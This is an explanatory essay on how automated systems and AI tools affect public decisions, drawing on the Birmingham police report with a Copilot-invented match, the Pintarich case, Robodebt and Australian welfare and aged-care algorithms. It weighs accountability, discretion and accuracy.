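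Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, in which the police and other bodies advise on safety at sports grounds, first discussed the match on 7 October. The police officer in charge of planning gave a spoken briefing that Cooke found broadly accurate. On 8 October a more senior officer asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair wrote back the next day to ask for clearer reasons, because the idea of excluding away fans had met with some challenge.

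The senior officer replied on 10 October with a letter that contained several false or exaggerated statements about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. The police briefed the group again on 16 October and did not repeat the letter's errors. The group chose the ban at that meeting, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day, advising the club to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

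The ban caused an outcry, and the prime minister called it the wrong decision. The chair then asked the police for a written report for another meeting on 24 October, which was meant to reconsider the whole matter. The invented match appeared in this report, eight days after the group chose the ban. The police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. Someone from the force later told inspectors that the claim came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

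The force did not admit this publicly until January. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He corrected himself by letter on 12 January. The committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot. It also saw evidence that this use was unauthorised.

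The match was one of many errors in the report of 24 October.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam disorder | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200 |
| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
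| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential areas |
| These fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

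### What the software contributed

Copilot produced the West Ham match. The Home Affairs Committee also saw evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, but that evidence is confidential, so it's hard to tell which rows of the table these were. At least one figure, the 5,000 officers, probably has a human explanation. The Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned that number when talking about a match in Paris involving the Israeli national team. The force's own records gave about 2,000 for Amsterdam, and Guildford later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption".

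The West Ham match can't have caused the original ban, because the group had already chosen the ban. The AI material in the letter of 10 October could have had some influence. Cooke noted that the letter's errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, even though the briefing of 16 October left those errors out. But the chair's request for a clearer rationale shows that by 9 October the police already preferred to have no away fans. The software most likely added support to a view the police already held. It then added more support when the group met to reconsider, and the match went ahead without the visiting fans.

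Both inquiries concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The errors fit this conclusion. Apart from the invented match, every claim in the table made either the disorder or the fans' part in it look worse than it was, and careless copying would probably have produced some errors in the other direction. A search tool can also give one-sided answers to a leading question, so the software may have contributed to the pattern. But the police had official Dutch reports of who went into the canal and still told the group the opposite. They had also consulted only the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries.

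Ordinary checks would have caught much of this. The force has an intelligence unit whose job includes validating such material, but some of the report never passed through it, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help write it. The advisory group didn't challenge the evidence either, though the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Anyone who had looked up West Ham's fixtures for November 2023 would have seen within a few minutes that the match was invented. An unchecked claim from a newspaper or a colleague could have reached the group in the same way.

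Article 22 and the Australian rule would have been little use here, even if they had applied in Birmingham. Both protect individuals whose personal data a program has processed, but the police report described a crowd. The rules may also not cover a program that recommends cutting bookings at one of the council's care homes, because a home is an organisation.

### Who holds the power

Nobody in Birmingham was eager to take responsibility for the ban. The elected police and crime commissioner for the West Midlands told MPs that the force had not made the decision and that the advisory group was accountable for it. But the group's role was to give advice, and according to the Home Affairs Committee, responsibility ultimately rested with the city council, which issues the ground's safety certificate. In Cooke's view, however, the police had argued their case so forcefully that the group had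 little or no option but to accept it. The council had the legal power to decide, but in practice the police came closest to making the decision.

Courts generally start by asking who holds the legal power to decide. A statute gives that power to a particular office-holder, such as a minister or a tax commissioner, who can delegate it only as far as the law allows. Whoever holds the power must also exercise it by considering the case, not simply adopting somebody else's answer. An automated system raises difficulties with both requirements, because the statute may not mention computers, and an official who approves everything a program proposes may not be exercising the power.

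### A letter that no one had read

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a letter that a computer had assembled from a template. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The statute gave this power only to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to deputy commissioners. An official named Celantano could use it in a deputy commissioner's name, but he wrongly believed that he needed a more senior colleague's approval to cancel more than A$75,000.

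After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano keyed some details into a template. The computer generated a letter, which went out on 8 December without Celantano reading it. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. As far as he knew, the office had let him off about A$318,000.

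The tax office later told Pintarich the letter was a mistake, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power in 2014 and couldn't use it a second time. His case therefore depended on whether the letter was a decision.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one. All three agreed that the letter, read naturally, accepted the lump sum in full settlement. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision generally has two elements, which AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) describes as a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of it. The letter provided only the second, because nobody at the tax office had concluded that Pintarich should be excused from the interest. Celantano had meant to arrange payment of the tax itself and leave the interest for later.

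This view has some merit. The statute allowed the office to cancel late-payment interest only if it was satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as special circumstances that made cancellation fair and reasonable. No official had considered these conditions. If the letter had been binding, a faulty template would have cost the public A$318,000.

Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process but thought this was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was handling that request and had deliberately caused a letter to go out. Kerr saw this as no different from Celantano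 dictating a letter, getting it back with a mistake and signing it without checking.

Kerr also objected that the tax office accepted the part of the letter about paying a lump sum as its decision, but disowned only the part about interest. If officials could do this, anyone who received an official letter would have to wonder what its sender had in mind. The bank had relied on the letter too. The majority expected such cases to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because human and automated work already depended on each other so much.

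On 17 October 2018 the High Court refused to hear an appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body. A commentator on the institute's blog found the question of whether a decision had been made intellectually interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

Kerr's approach seems better for automated systems, mainly because it still lets courts and agencies correct mistakes. Under it, a court can accept that a letter is a decision and then ask whether the decision was lawful. Kerr noted that in some circumstances an agency may treat a seriously flawed decision as having no effect and decide again, but the tax office chose not to argue this. On the majority's view, a letter from a fully automated system might not be a decision. Its recipient couldn't safely rely on good news, and might find it harder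 to challenge bad news in a court that reviews decisions. However, the majority was describing what decisions generally involve, in a case where a person had typed in the details, so a later court could still treat a fully automated system differently.

The European judges applied the word "decision" to a score that no person had produced, because they wanted to bring the score within a rule that protects people. The Australian majority had to determine whether an official had used a statutory power, so it looked for evidence that someone had made up their mind.

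### Statutes that adopt the computer's answer

Parliaments can avoid the problem through legislation. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which provides for computer programs to make decisions that stand as the decisions of a government agency. If a program rejects a proposed name when nobody is at work, the agency has still made a decision. The applicant knows whom to complain to, and the agency can't deny having made a decision on the grounds that no official considered the matter. Kerr described such laws as still uncommon in 2018.

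A clause like this establishes who is responsible, but it doesn't mean that anyone exercised judgement. That matters little if the program only checks whether a name is already taken. The clause is harder to defend if the law requires the decision-maker to be satisfied that something is fair and reasonable, as in Pintarich's case, because it would then attribute an opinion to an agency where nobody had formed one. Germany has dealt with this by limiting what it automates. Since 2017 it has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where the law leaves no discretion, according to Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated administrative decisions and due process*.

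Ferrari Zumbini compared several legal systems and found that officials increasingly exercise discretion in advance, when they design an algorithm. On this view, an agency that programs a cut-off of 80% makes a choice that affects every later case, even if no official looks at any of them. The people who chose the cut-off may be easier to identify than anyone who decided a particular case. Ferrari Zumbini also proposes classifying decisions as human, automated or hybrid. Most of the difficult cases are hybrids, including Pintarich's letter and the ranked list of housing applicants.

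### Keeping delegated decisions accountable

Even a clear statute doesn't ensure that anyone keeps control of what the software does. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) draws on American administrative law for conditions that might help people keep that control. The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, for instance to set the thresholds at which a company must test its systems for danger, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. But delegating administrative decisions to software raises a similar problem. Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than the legislatures do and may drift from their original purpose.

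One condition is that the delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be extremely explicit about the power it delegates on questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that some matters should stay entirely with people, or at least under close human direction. For the invented council, "manage the care budget" would be far too broad an instruction to a program. It would be better to instruct the program to adjust advance bookings to the number of residents the council expects to support, and give it no power to end a contract or move a resident.

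Procedure can make up for some of what an overseer doesn't understand. A court may be unable to judge whether an agency has set the right limit for a chemical, but it can check that the agency considered the whole record and gave reasons. Those must be the reasons the agency actually acted on, not a plausible justification invented afterwards. The Birmingham advisory group came close to breaking this rule. In the Home Affairs Committee's view, it accepted the ban on so little evidence that it had to ask for further justification afterwards, which gave the police the opportunity to strengthen their case with false claims.

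Language models make this danger worse because they can write a persuasive justification for almost any conclusion in seconds. Caputo is more hopeful, and suggests that overseers could eventually learn more about a model's reasons by inspecting its workings than they can learn about a human agency's. Until a public body can do this reliably, it is safer to save the records, the instructions and the draft as they stood when the official made the decision, and to date anything written later separately.

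Public participation is another condition, partly because the people affected often know things that the agency doesn't. West Midlands Police consulted a national Jewish organisation before recommending the ban but spoke directly to Birmingham's Jewish community only afterwards. The committee thought this might have weakened the decision as well as damaging trust, since the force missed a chance to hear a different view of the fans. In the council's case, a manager at the northern care home might explain that occupancy had fallen because ten rooms were being redecorated.

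The comparison with agencies is limited because an agency has a head whom legislators can question and, if necessary, remove, while a program has no such person unless the public body appoints one. Caputo accepts that an accountable person may still need to make the final decision on important thresholds, and suggests human approval for very large changes in how an AI system allocates resources. The council could let its program cut a home's bookings by up to 5% a month and require a named manager to approve any larger cut. It would also need to limit the total, because fourteen consecutive cuts of 5% would remove more than half of the home's bookings without anyone's approval.

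## Rules and discretion: which judgements a machine can carry out

Suppose an Australian jobseeker misses a morning appointment with her employment adviser and turns up the same afternoon. Before the benefits agency can stop her payments, it has to settle four questions, and only the last involves discretion.

| Question | Kind of task | How a program could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did she miss the appointment? | Fact-finding | The record is missing or false |
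| How much money would she lose? | Calculation | The formula differs from the law |
| Did she have a reasonable excuse? | Interpreting a vague word | The program's list of excuses is too short |
| Should the agency stop her payments? | Discretion | The program ignores something that matters in her case |

Two officials who disagree about a date or a sum can't both be right. If they disagree about whether oversleeping after a night shift is a reasonable excuse, the answer is less clear, but an appeal tribunal can still decide that one of them misapplied the word "reasonable". Officials using discretion can reach different decisions and both be right. One might stop the payments and another might let the claimant off with a warning, and both decisions would be lawful as long as each official considered the relevant circumstances and used the power for its proper purpose.

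A rule-based system is very well suited to calculation, but it is suited to fact-finding only if the records contain the facts. Before it can apply a vague term, someone has to define the term precisely, for instance by replacing "reasonable excuse" with a list of ten accepted excuses. A person whose excuse isn't on the list then loses a case she might have won. Discretion is harder still to automate, because the law requires an official to consider the particular case, and a program that stops payments whenever it finds no excuse skips that step.

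### From the caseworker to the designer

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of official discretion in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle properly, and their instructions are often vague or contradictory. They cope by developing routines, such as sorting people into types and rationing their own time. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy the public gets, even where it differs from the legislation.

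In 2002 two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, described how computers had changed the handling of student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once assessed each case on paper. Later they typed the details into a computer that guided them towards an answer, and eventually the computer handled nearly all the cases by itself. The remaining officials mostly designed the system, translated legislation into rules for it or dealt with complaints. Much of the discretion had therefore passed to the designers. While a caseworker might help one student by taking a generous view of what counts as living away from home, the definition a designer programs affects every student in the country.

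Caseworkers sometimes resist software that limits their discretion. The Canadian province of Ontario introduced welfare software to curb what it saw as excessive generosity. According to Bednarz and Zalnieriute, caseworkers lost their authority to decide to the software and responded with complicated workarounds to regain some of it. The workarounds may well have helped claimants who didn't fit the software's menu options. But they also make decisions harder to check, because an auditor may find only the option a caseworker picked and not the real reason.

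### Policies and fetters

An official with discretion may not fetter it, which means binding it in advance with a rigid rule. The leading British case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971). The Board could give firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the refusal. It accepted that a department with many applications may need a policy, even one so precise that it looks like a rule. But the department must remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and the Board had listened to British Oxygen.

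The case leaves room for a program to apply the usual policy, as long as someone with the power to depart from it can consider unusual circumstances before the decision takes effect. The invented council could adopt 80% occupancy as its normal threshold for keeping its bookings at a care home, provided that somebody would listen to a manager who explained that decorators had closed ten rooms. If the program cut the bookings regardless, the policy would fetter the council's discretion. Bednarz and Zalnieriute similarly warn that, in Australian law, automating a discretionary decision may amount to a failure to exercise the discretion lawfully.

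### An average in place of a fact

The calculation at the centre of Robodebt involved no discretion, although people often cite the scheme as a case of a machine exercising judgement badly. The law fixed the formula, and the amount of benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The scheme went wrong in establishing those earnings.

The tax office's records gave a person's income for a year but didn't show when in the year they had earned it. If someone didn't supply fortnightly details, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as that person's income in every fortnight.

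In a simplified example, a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$19,500, an average of A$750 a fortnight. She claims a benefit only while she is out of work. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, though the real rates were different.

| | Income per fortnight out of work | Benefit per fortnight | Benefit over 13 fortnights |
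|---|---|---|---|
| What she really earned | A$0 | A$600 | A$7,800 |
| What averaging assumes | A$750 | A$275 | A$3,575 |
| Apparent debt | | A$325 | A$4,225 |

She reported her income correctly and received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging assigns half her wages to the months when she had no job, so she seems to owe A$4,225.

Averaging income can be harmless for someone who claims benefits all year. A man who earns A$300 and A$500 in alternate fortnights should get A$500 and A$400 in benefit, an average of A$450. The formula gives the same A$450 when applied to his average income of A$400. So averaging does the most damage to people who move between work and benefits, as many people on unemployment benefit do.

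The Royal Commission into Robodebt found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. Social security law tied a person's entitlement to their income in particular fortnights, and an annual average did not prove what they had earned in each one. In practice, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Bednarz and Zalnieriute report that the external tribunal corrected only 0.05% of the errors. They contrast this with a Swedish student welfare programme in which case officers explained differences in income and gave people an immediate chance to correct the figures.

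A human official who relied on the same averages would have raised the same false debts. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, made a separate and much longer-lasting error by unlawfully apportioning people's earnings between fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*. But with the averaged debts, an official who could ring an employer might have found the missing fact. The Royal Commission concluded that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, quotes that passage in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

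### When "must" became "may"

The Ombudsman's own investigation concerned a decision that did require discretion. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that Deloitte reviewed, jobseekers get demerits for missing compulsory tasks, and those with enough demerits enter a penalty stage. In that stage, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the agency cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. In August 2025 a jobseeker with a partner could receive A$715.10 a fortnight, so four weeks without it would cost about A$1,430.

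Until April 2022 the law stated that the head of the employment department "must" impose the penalty at that point. Parliament then changed the word to "may". The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. From then on, an official who rejected a jobseeker's excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate.

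As before, officials at Services Australia decided whether the excuse was reasonable and recorded the failure, and the computer system then cancelled the payment automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the officials did not consider the new question either. By Information Age's count, 964 people lost their payments this way before the department paused such cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 lost theirs after the pause, under a related section of the Act, because the department did not pause cancellations under that section until September.

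The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. His opinion is not a court ruling, but both agencies accepted his seven recommendations. The Act already allowed computer programs to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the department head's own. The department could therefore use a computer, but it still had to consider each person's circumstances. The program had matched the law until Parliament changed one word, and the agencies' quality checks then failed to catch the mismatch for two years.

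An official took part in all 964 cancellations, but their role ended once they had rejected the excuse, and no one was responsible for choosing the penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to ensure their systems don't constrain a discretion or cause staff to overlook something the law tells them to consider. To follow that advice, the software would have needed to stop after the official rejected the excuse and require a separate, reasoned choice about the penalty.

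Parliament had anticipated some of these problems. The same 2022 legislation required the department head to draw up a framework to protect people who used digital employment services, covering matters such as natural justice and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the department had still not produced the framework because it wanted it to fit a government-wide policy on automation. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued a framework and revised it afterwards.

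A second Ombudsman's report followed in December 2025, and the department accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). On 19 October 2026 the department announced that cancellations would resume a week later. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that the department had not shown how its new processes would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions. It added that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties, and that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled in a single year before the pause. That figure must include far more than the cancellations for a third failure in the penalty stage, but it gives some idea of how many people the restored powers could affect.

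### An assessment that assessors cannot change

In aged care, the law itself removed the discretion. Since November 2025, older Australians who want subsidised care under the Support at Home programme have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. A rule-based algorithm then sets the level of funding and a separate one sets the person's priority in the queue, and the assessor can't change either result.

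Australia's aged care funding has eight levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A mistake of one level can change the funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. Against expert advice, the government removed the power to override the algorithm. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

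The health department argues that funding is limited and that standardisation allocates it consistently and equitably. This argument has some merit, because an assessor who is generous to one person may lengthen the wait for another. But a standardised tool can also repeat the same error, so much depends on how the designers chose the scores. Hindustan Times explains that the best method would be to assess many people, see what care they then needed and check whether it worked. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the answers to the assessment to estimate how much support a person would need. The tool also combines 11 established tests, each with its own margin of error.

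A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, put the rise in requests at nearly sixfold. The department had completed more than 200,000 assessments in the year to June 2025. If it kept up that rate, well under 1% of people asked for a review. The rest didn't necessarily get the right level, because many people don't know how the tool reached its result, and someone who is frail may not want to spend months arguing about it.

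In findings published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023. The Ombudsman replied that these involved an earlier version of the tool and earlier legislation.

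The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the watchdog considered many outcomes inappropriate, but an error rate cannot be calculated from that. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* reports one family's complaint that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor who had met her might have given her higher priority.

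The two Australian cases need different remedies. The employment department could obey the law by changing its software and procedures. For aged care, Parliament would have to change the law, and the Ombudsman recommended that it let officials substitute their own decision for a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The aged care department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower route by which assessors can refer complex cases to it. The Ombudsman doubted that this route was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

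The department could allow overrides without destroying consistency if it required a written reason for each one and looked for patterns. If assessors kept raising the level for people with dementia, the department could find out whether the scoring was too low for them or the assessors were too generous.

The Senate has passed a private member's bill that would require the tool to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement. The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July. It would also give people assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). In late November a Senate committee was still urging an immediate law change to allow human overrides, one of 19 recommendations listed in HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects a review route for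 exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

### The argument for decisions that people must make

Relying on an override assumes that software may decide most cases as long as a person can step in. A stronger view is that software should never make certain decisions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued this in the 1970s because, he said, computers lack compassion and wisdom. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without claiming that machines judge badly, and calls such decisions the "non-delegable core".

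1. A decision by the state is legitimate only if someone bears responsibility for it, and others can punish, remove or overrule that person.
2. It must be possible to trace the authority to decide back to the public. In a ministry, the chain runs from the official to the minister, then to parliament and the voters.
3. Some decisions affect fundamental rights, involve coercion, have irreversible consequences or require a moral judgement about circumstances that nobody could fully specify beforehand. In these, a responsible person must take part in the act of deciding. Supervision from a distance or a review afterwards is not enough.
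4. Software can't bear responsibility, although people can log its outputs and inspect how it works.
5. Therefore people must make these decisions, however good the software becomes.

Engin and colleagues intend their argument to hold even if the software outperforms officials. They expect better software to increase the pressure to delegate, because officials will find it harder to justify disagreeing with a system that is usually right. They accept that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. In their view, this improves the decision but does not make anyone answerable for it. Having a second AI system check the first would not help, because there would still be no person at the end of the process who answers for the decision.

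Another objection is that people write the rules, so a decision under those rules is already a human one. Engin and colleagues reply that they mean decisions that rules can't settle in advance. This is a good answer for moral judgement, but not for everything else on their list. A state pension concerns the right to social security and a speeding fine is coercive, yet exact rules can settle both, such as whether a claimant has turned 67 or not. The list is therefore too broad, unless a decision belongs to the core only when it involves both serious consequences and open-ended judgement. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out the boundary in areas such as welfare and immigration.

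The third premise is the most doubtful. Ministers have always answered for thousands of decisions they never saw, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't answer for a program's decisions too. One possible reply is that a named official stood behind each of those decisions and could have refused to make it. But an official's presence guarantees less than the premise suggests, since officials took part in all 964 cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework without considering whether to cancel.

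Engin and colleagues also cite Robodebt, in which the government gradually removed human review and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The example supports their first premise better than their third. A senior official responsible for confirming that averaging was lawful could have stopped the scheme without deciding any individual cases.

### Hurried officials and language models

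Critics of the non-delegable core can also appeal to Lipsky. Without a program, a claimant is more likely to face a tired official with 60 files than a wise one with an hour to spare. The tired official has learned to refuse certain types of claim almost automatically. If that official never makes an exception, the claimant gains little discretion from having a human decide.

Language models have strengthened this reply. A rule-based system can respond only to circumstances its designers thought of, but a language model can read the whole file. It could find the adviser's note that the jobseeker came in the afternoon and recommend a warning, even though no one had written a rule about late arrivals. The chapter on welfare in Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) doubted that chatbots could adapt well enough to vulnerable people. It described Nadia, a chatbot for Australia's disability scheme that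 never got beyond a pilot, partly because one wrong decision could disrupt a person's life. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the doubt about ability is much weaker, but a wrong decision can still do as much harm.

There are still reasons for caution. The decisive fact may not be in the file. A caseworker might learn from a conversation that a claimant missed an appointment to avoid a violent partner, something the claimant would perhaps not tell a machine. A model may also give weight to something the law forbids officials to consider, and it could do so in every similar case. Automated decisions also face a legal difficulty, because the majority in *Pintarich* held that a decision generally requires somebody to have made up their mind.

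The disagreement is about whether accountability requires a person to judge each claimant's case, or only requires someone to answer for how the agency judges cases in general. For a routine payment, general responsibility seems enough. If an agency is about to take away a person's income on a matter of judgement, it is safer to have a person judge the case, at least until there is good evidence of how well models exercise discretion. That way, the claimant can explain her circumstances to someone who has the power to act on them.

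Automation could give officials more time for cases that need judgement. Suppose officials have 100 hours for 1,000 cases, or six minutes each. If software approves the 900 straightforward claims and refers the other 100, the officials have an hour for each of those. The benefit depends on the agency keeping the officials, and many agencies automate to employ fewer.

### Laws that authorise automated discretion

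The Australian government's 2026 bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled people. According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, as reported by iTnews in July, these determinations include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Including the last item seems designed to prevent the argument that succeeded in *Pintarich*.

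Cost was a large part of the case for the bill as a whole. The scheme costs A$56 billion and has 775,000 participants, compared with an original estimate of about 410,000. The government wanted to cut A$38 billion from projected spending within four years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*. The agency that runs the scheme justified its new method of planning support as fairer, more consistent and easier for participants.

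The agency also promised in December 2025 that trained staff would always approve the plans. Earlier that month, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*, *The Guardian* had reported an internal briefing which suggested that computers would generate plans and staff would be unable to amend them. Both could be true, in which case staff could approve a plan but not change it, and would be in much the same position as aged-care assessors.

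Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement and affect people's most basic rights. He wanted much stronger safeguards against unlawful decisions and argued that the bill would instead make automated decisions harder to review. The present Human Rights Commission was also concerned about the minister's new powers to cut support across whole sections of the scheme, with very few ways to challenge their use.

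Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to NDIS (2026). Weisenberger (2026), in *Robodebt encore?*, reported that Parliament voted amid denials about automation and the role of Palantir, an American data company. The definition of "evaluative determination" given here comes from the bill as it stood before the final votes.

A clause of this kind can establish that a computer may make a decision, but probably not that the decision was made properly. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, the law attributed a computer's decisions to the department head, but the Ombudsman still found the cancellations unlawful because nobody had weighed the circumstances. The NDIS agency could face the same objection if it uses a program that considers three facts when the statute calls for ten. A government-wide law might eventually set common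 standards. In July the government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies.

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, which went to its first reading on 29 May 2026, is broader. It would allow automated decisions on any benefit matter, according to the Green Party (2026), which opposes it. The party's spokesperson, Ricardo Menéndez March, argued that a computer can't weigh what a family needs to put food on the table this week, or the consequences of refusing to help. This is a strong objection to automating refusals of emergency payments, where officials have to judge how badly someone needs the money, but a much weaker one to automating decisions on a pension that depends mainly on age and years of residence.

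## Accuracy, consistency and unequal errors

Leaving a decision to an official protects people only if officials judge reasonably well, but officials often disagree with one another. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) gave 50 federal judges in the north-eastern United States the same case files and asked what sentences they would pass. For one man convicted of extortion, the answers ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 5%.

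Tiredness may also affect officials' decisions. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. Critics pointed out that prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard last, so tiredness probably explains less of the drop than it first seemed. More ordinary mistakes also add up. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts official errors in British benefits at £1.1 billion overpaid and £1.2 billion underpaid in 2025-26, out of £311.2 billion spent.

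The argument for automation starts from these failings. Software doesn't get tired or take a dislike to anyone, and an agency can measure how often it is wrong and for whom. Caputo adds that a known problem in an algorithm may be fixable in a way that would not work with a person. If a model is also more accurate than officials, keeping them in charge means accepting more wrong decisions in order to have a person decide.

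### People and models on the same cases

In the best-known comparison, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants in New York City would fail to return to court if released on bail. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the more or less random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since these defendants' behaviour was on record, and let the model choose which of them to jail. In one simulation, following the model cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

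Researchers have since given language models tests designed for judges. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case that depended on which state's law applied. Posner and Saran later gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Their earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2025), compared an older model, GPT-4o, with 31 federal judges on a simulated war crimes appeal. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges but not the model, while precedent influenced the model but not the judges.

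These experiments measure how faithfully someone applies the law to an agreed set of facts. A benefits official usually has to establish the facts first, and there is less evidence from that kind of work. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to spot child maintenance arrangements that may break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's own estimate that this keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears and saves the work of 49 full-time staff. A false alarm here probably leads to little more than an unnecessary phone call to a family, which makes this a good place to use an imperfect model.

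### What counts as the right answer

An accuracy score compares a model's answers with whatever the records treat as correct. Another DWP model scores requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for new claimants waiting for their first payment of the main working-age benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) counts a flag as correct if an official then refused the advance, so an honest claimant who couldn't find a document in time may be counted as a successful detection.

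DWP sometimes records an overpayment as the claimant's error when the claimant failed to declare another benefit properly, even though DWP's own files showed that benefit. The National Audit Office thinks these are official errors. Overpayments from a failure to take account of other benefits came to an estimated £62 million in 2025-26. A model trained on DWP's labels would learn to attribute the disputed overpayments to claimants' mistakes rather than the department's.

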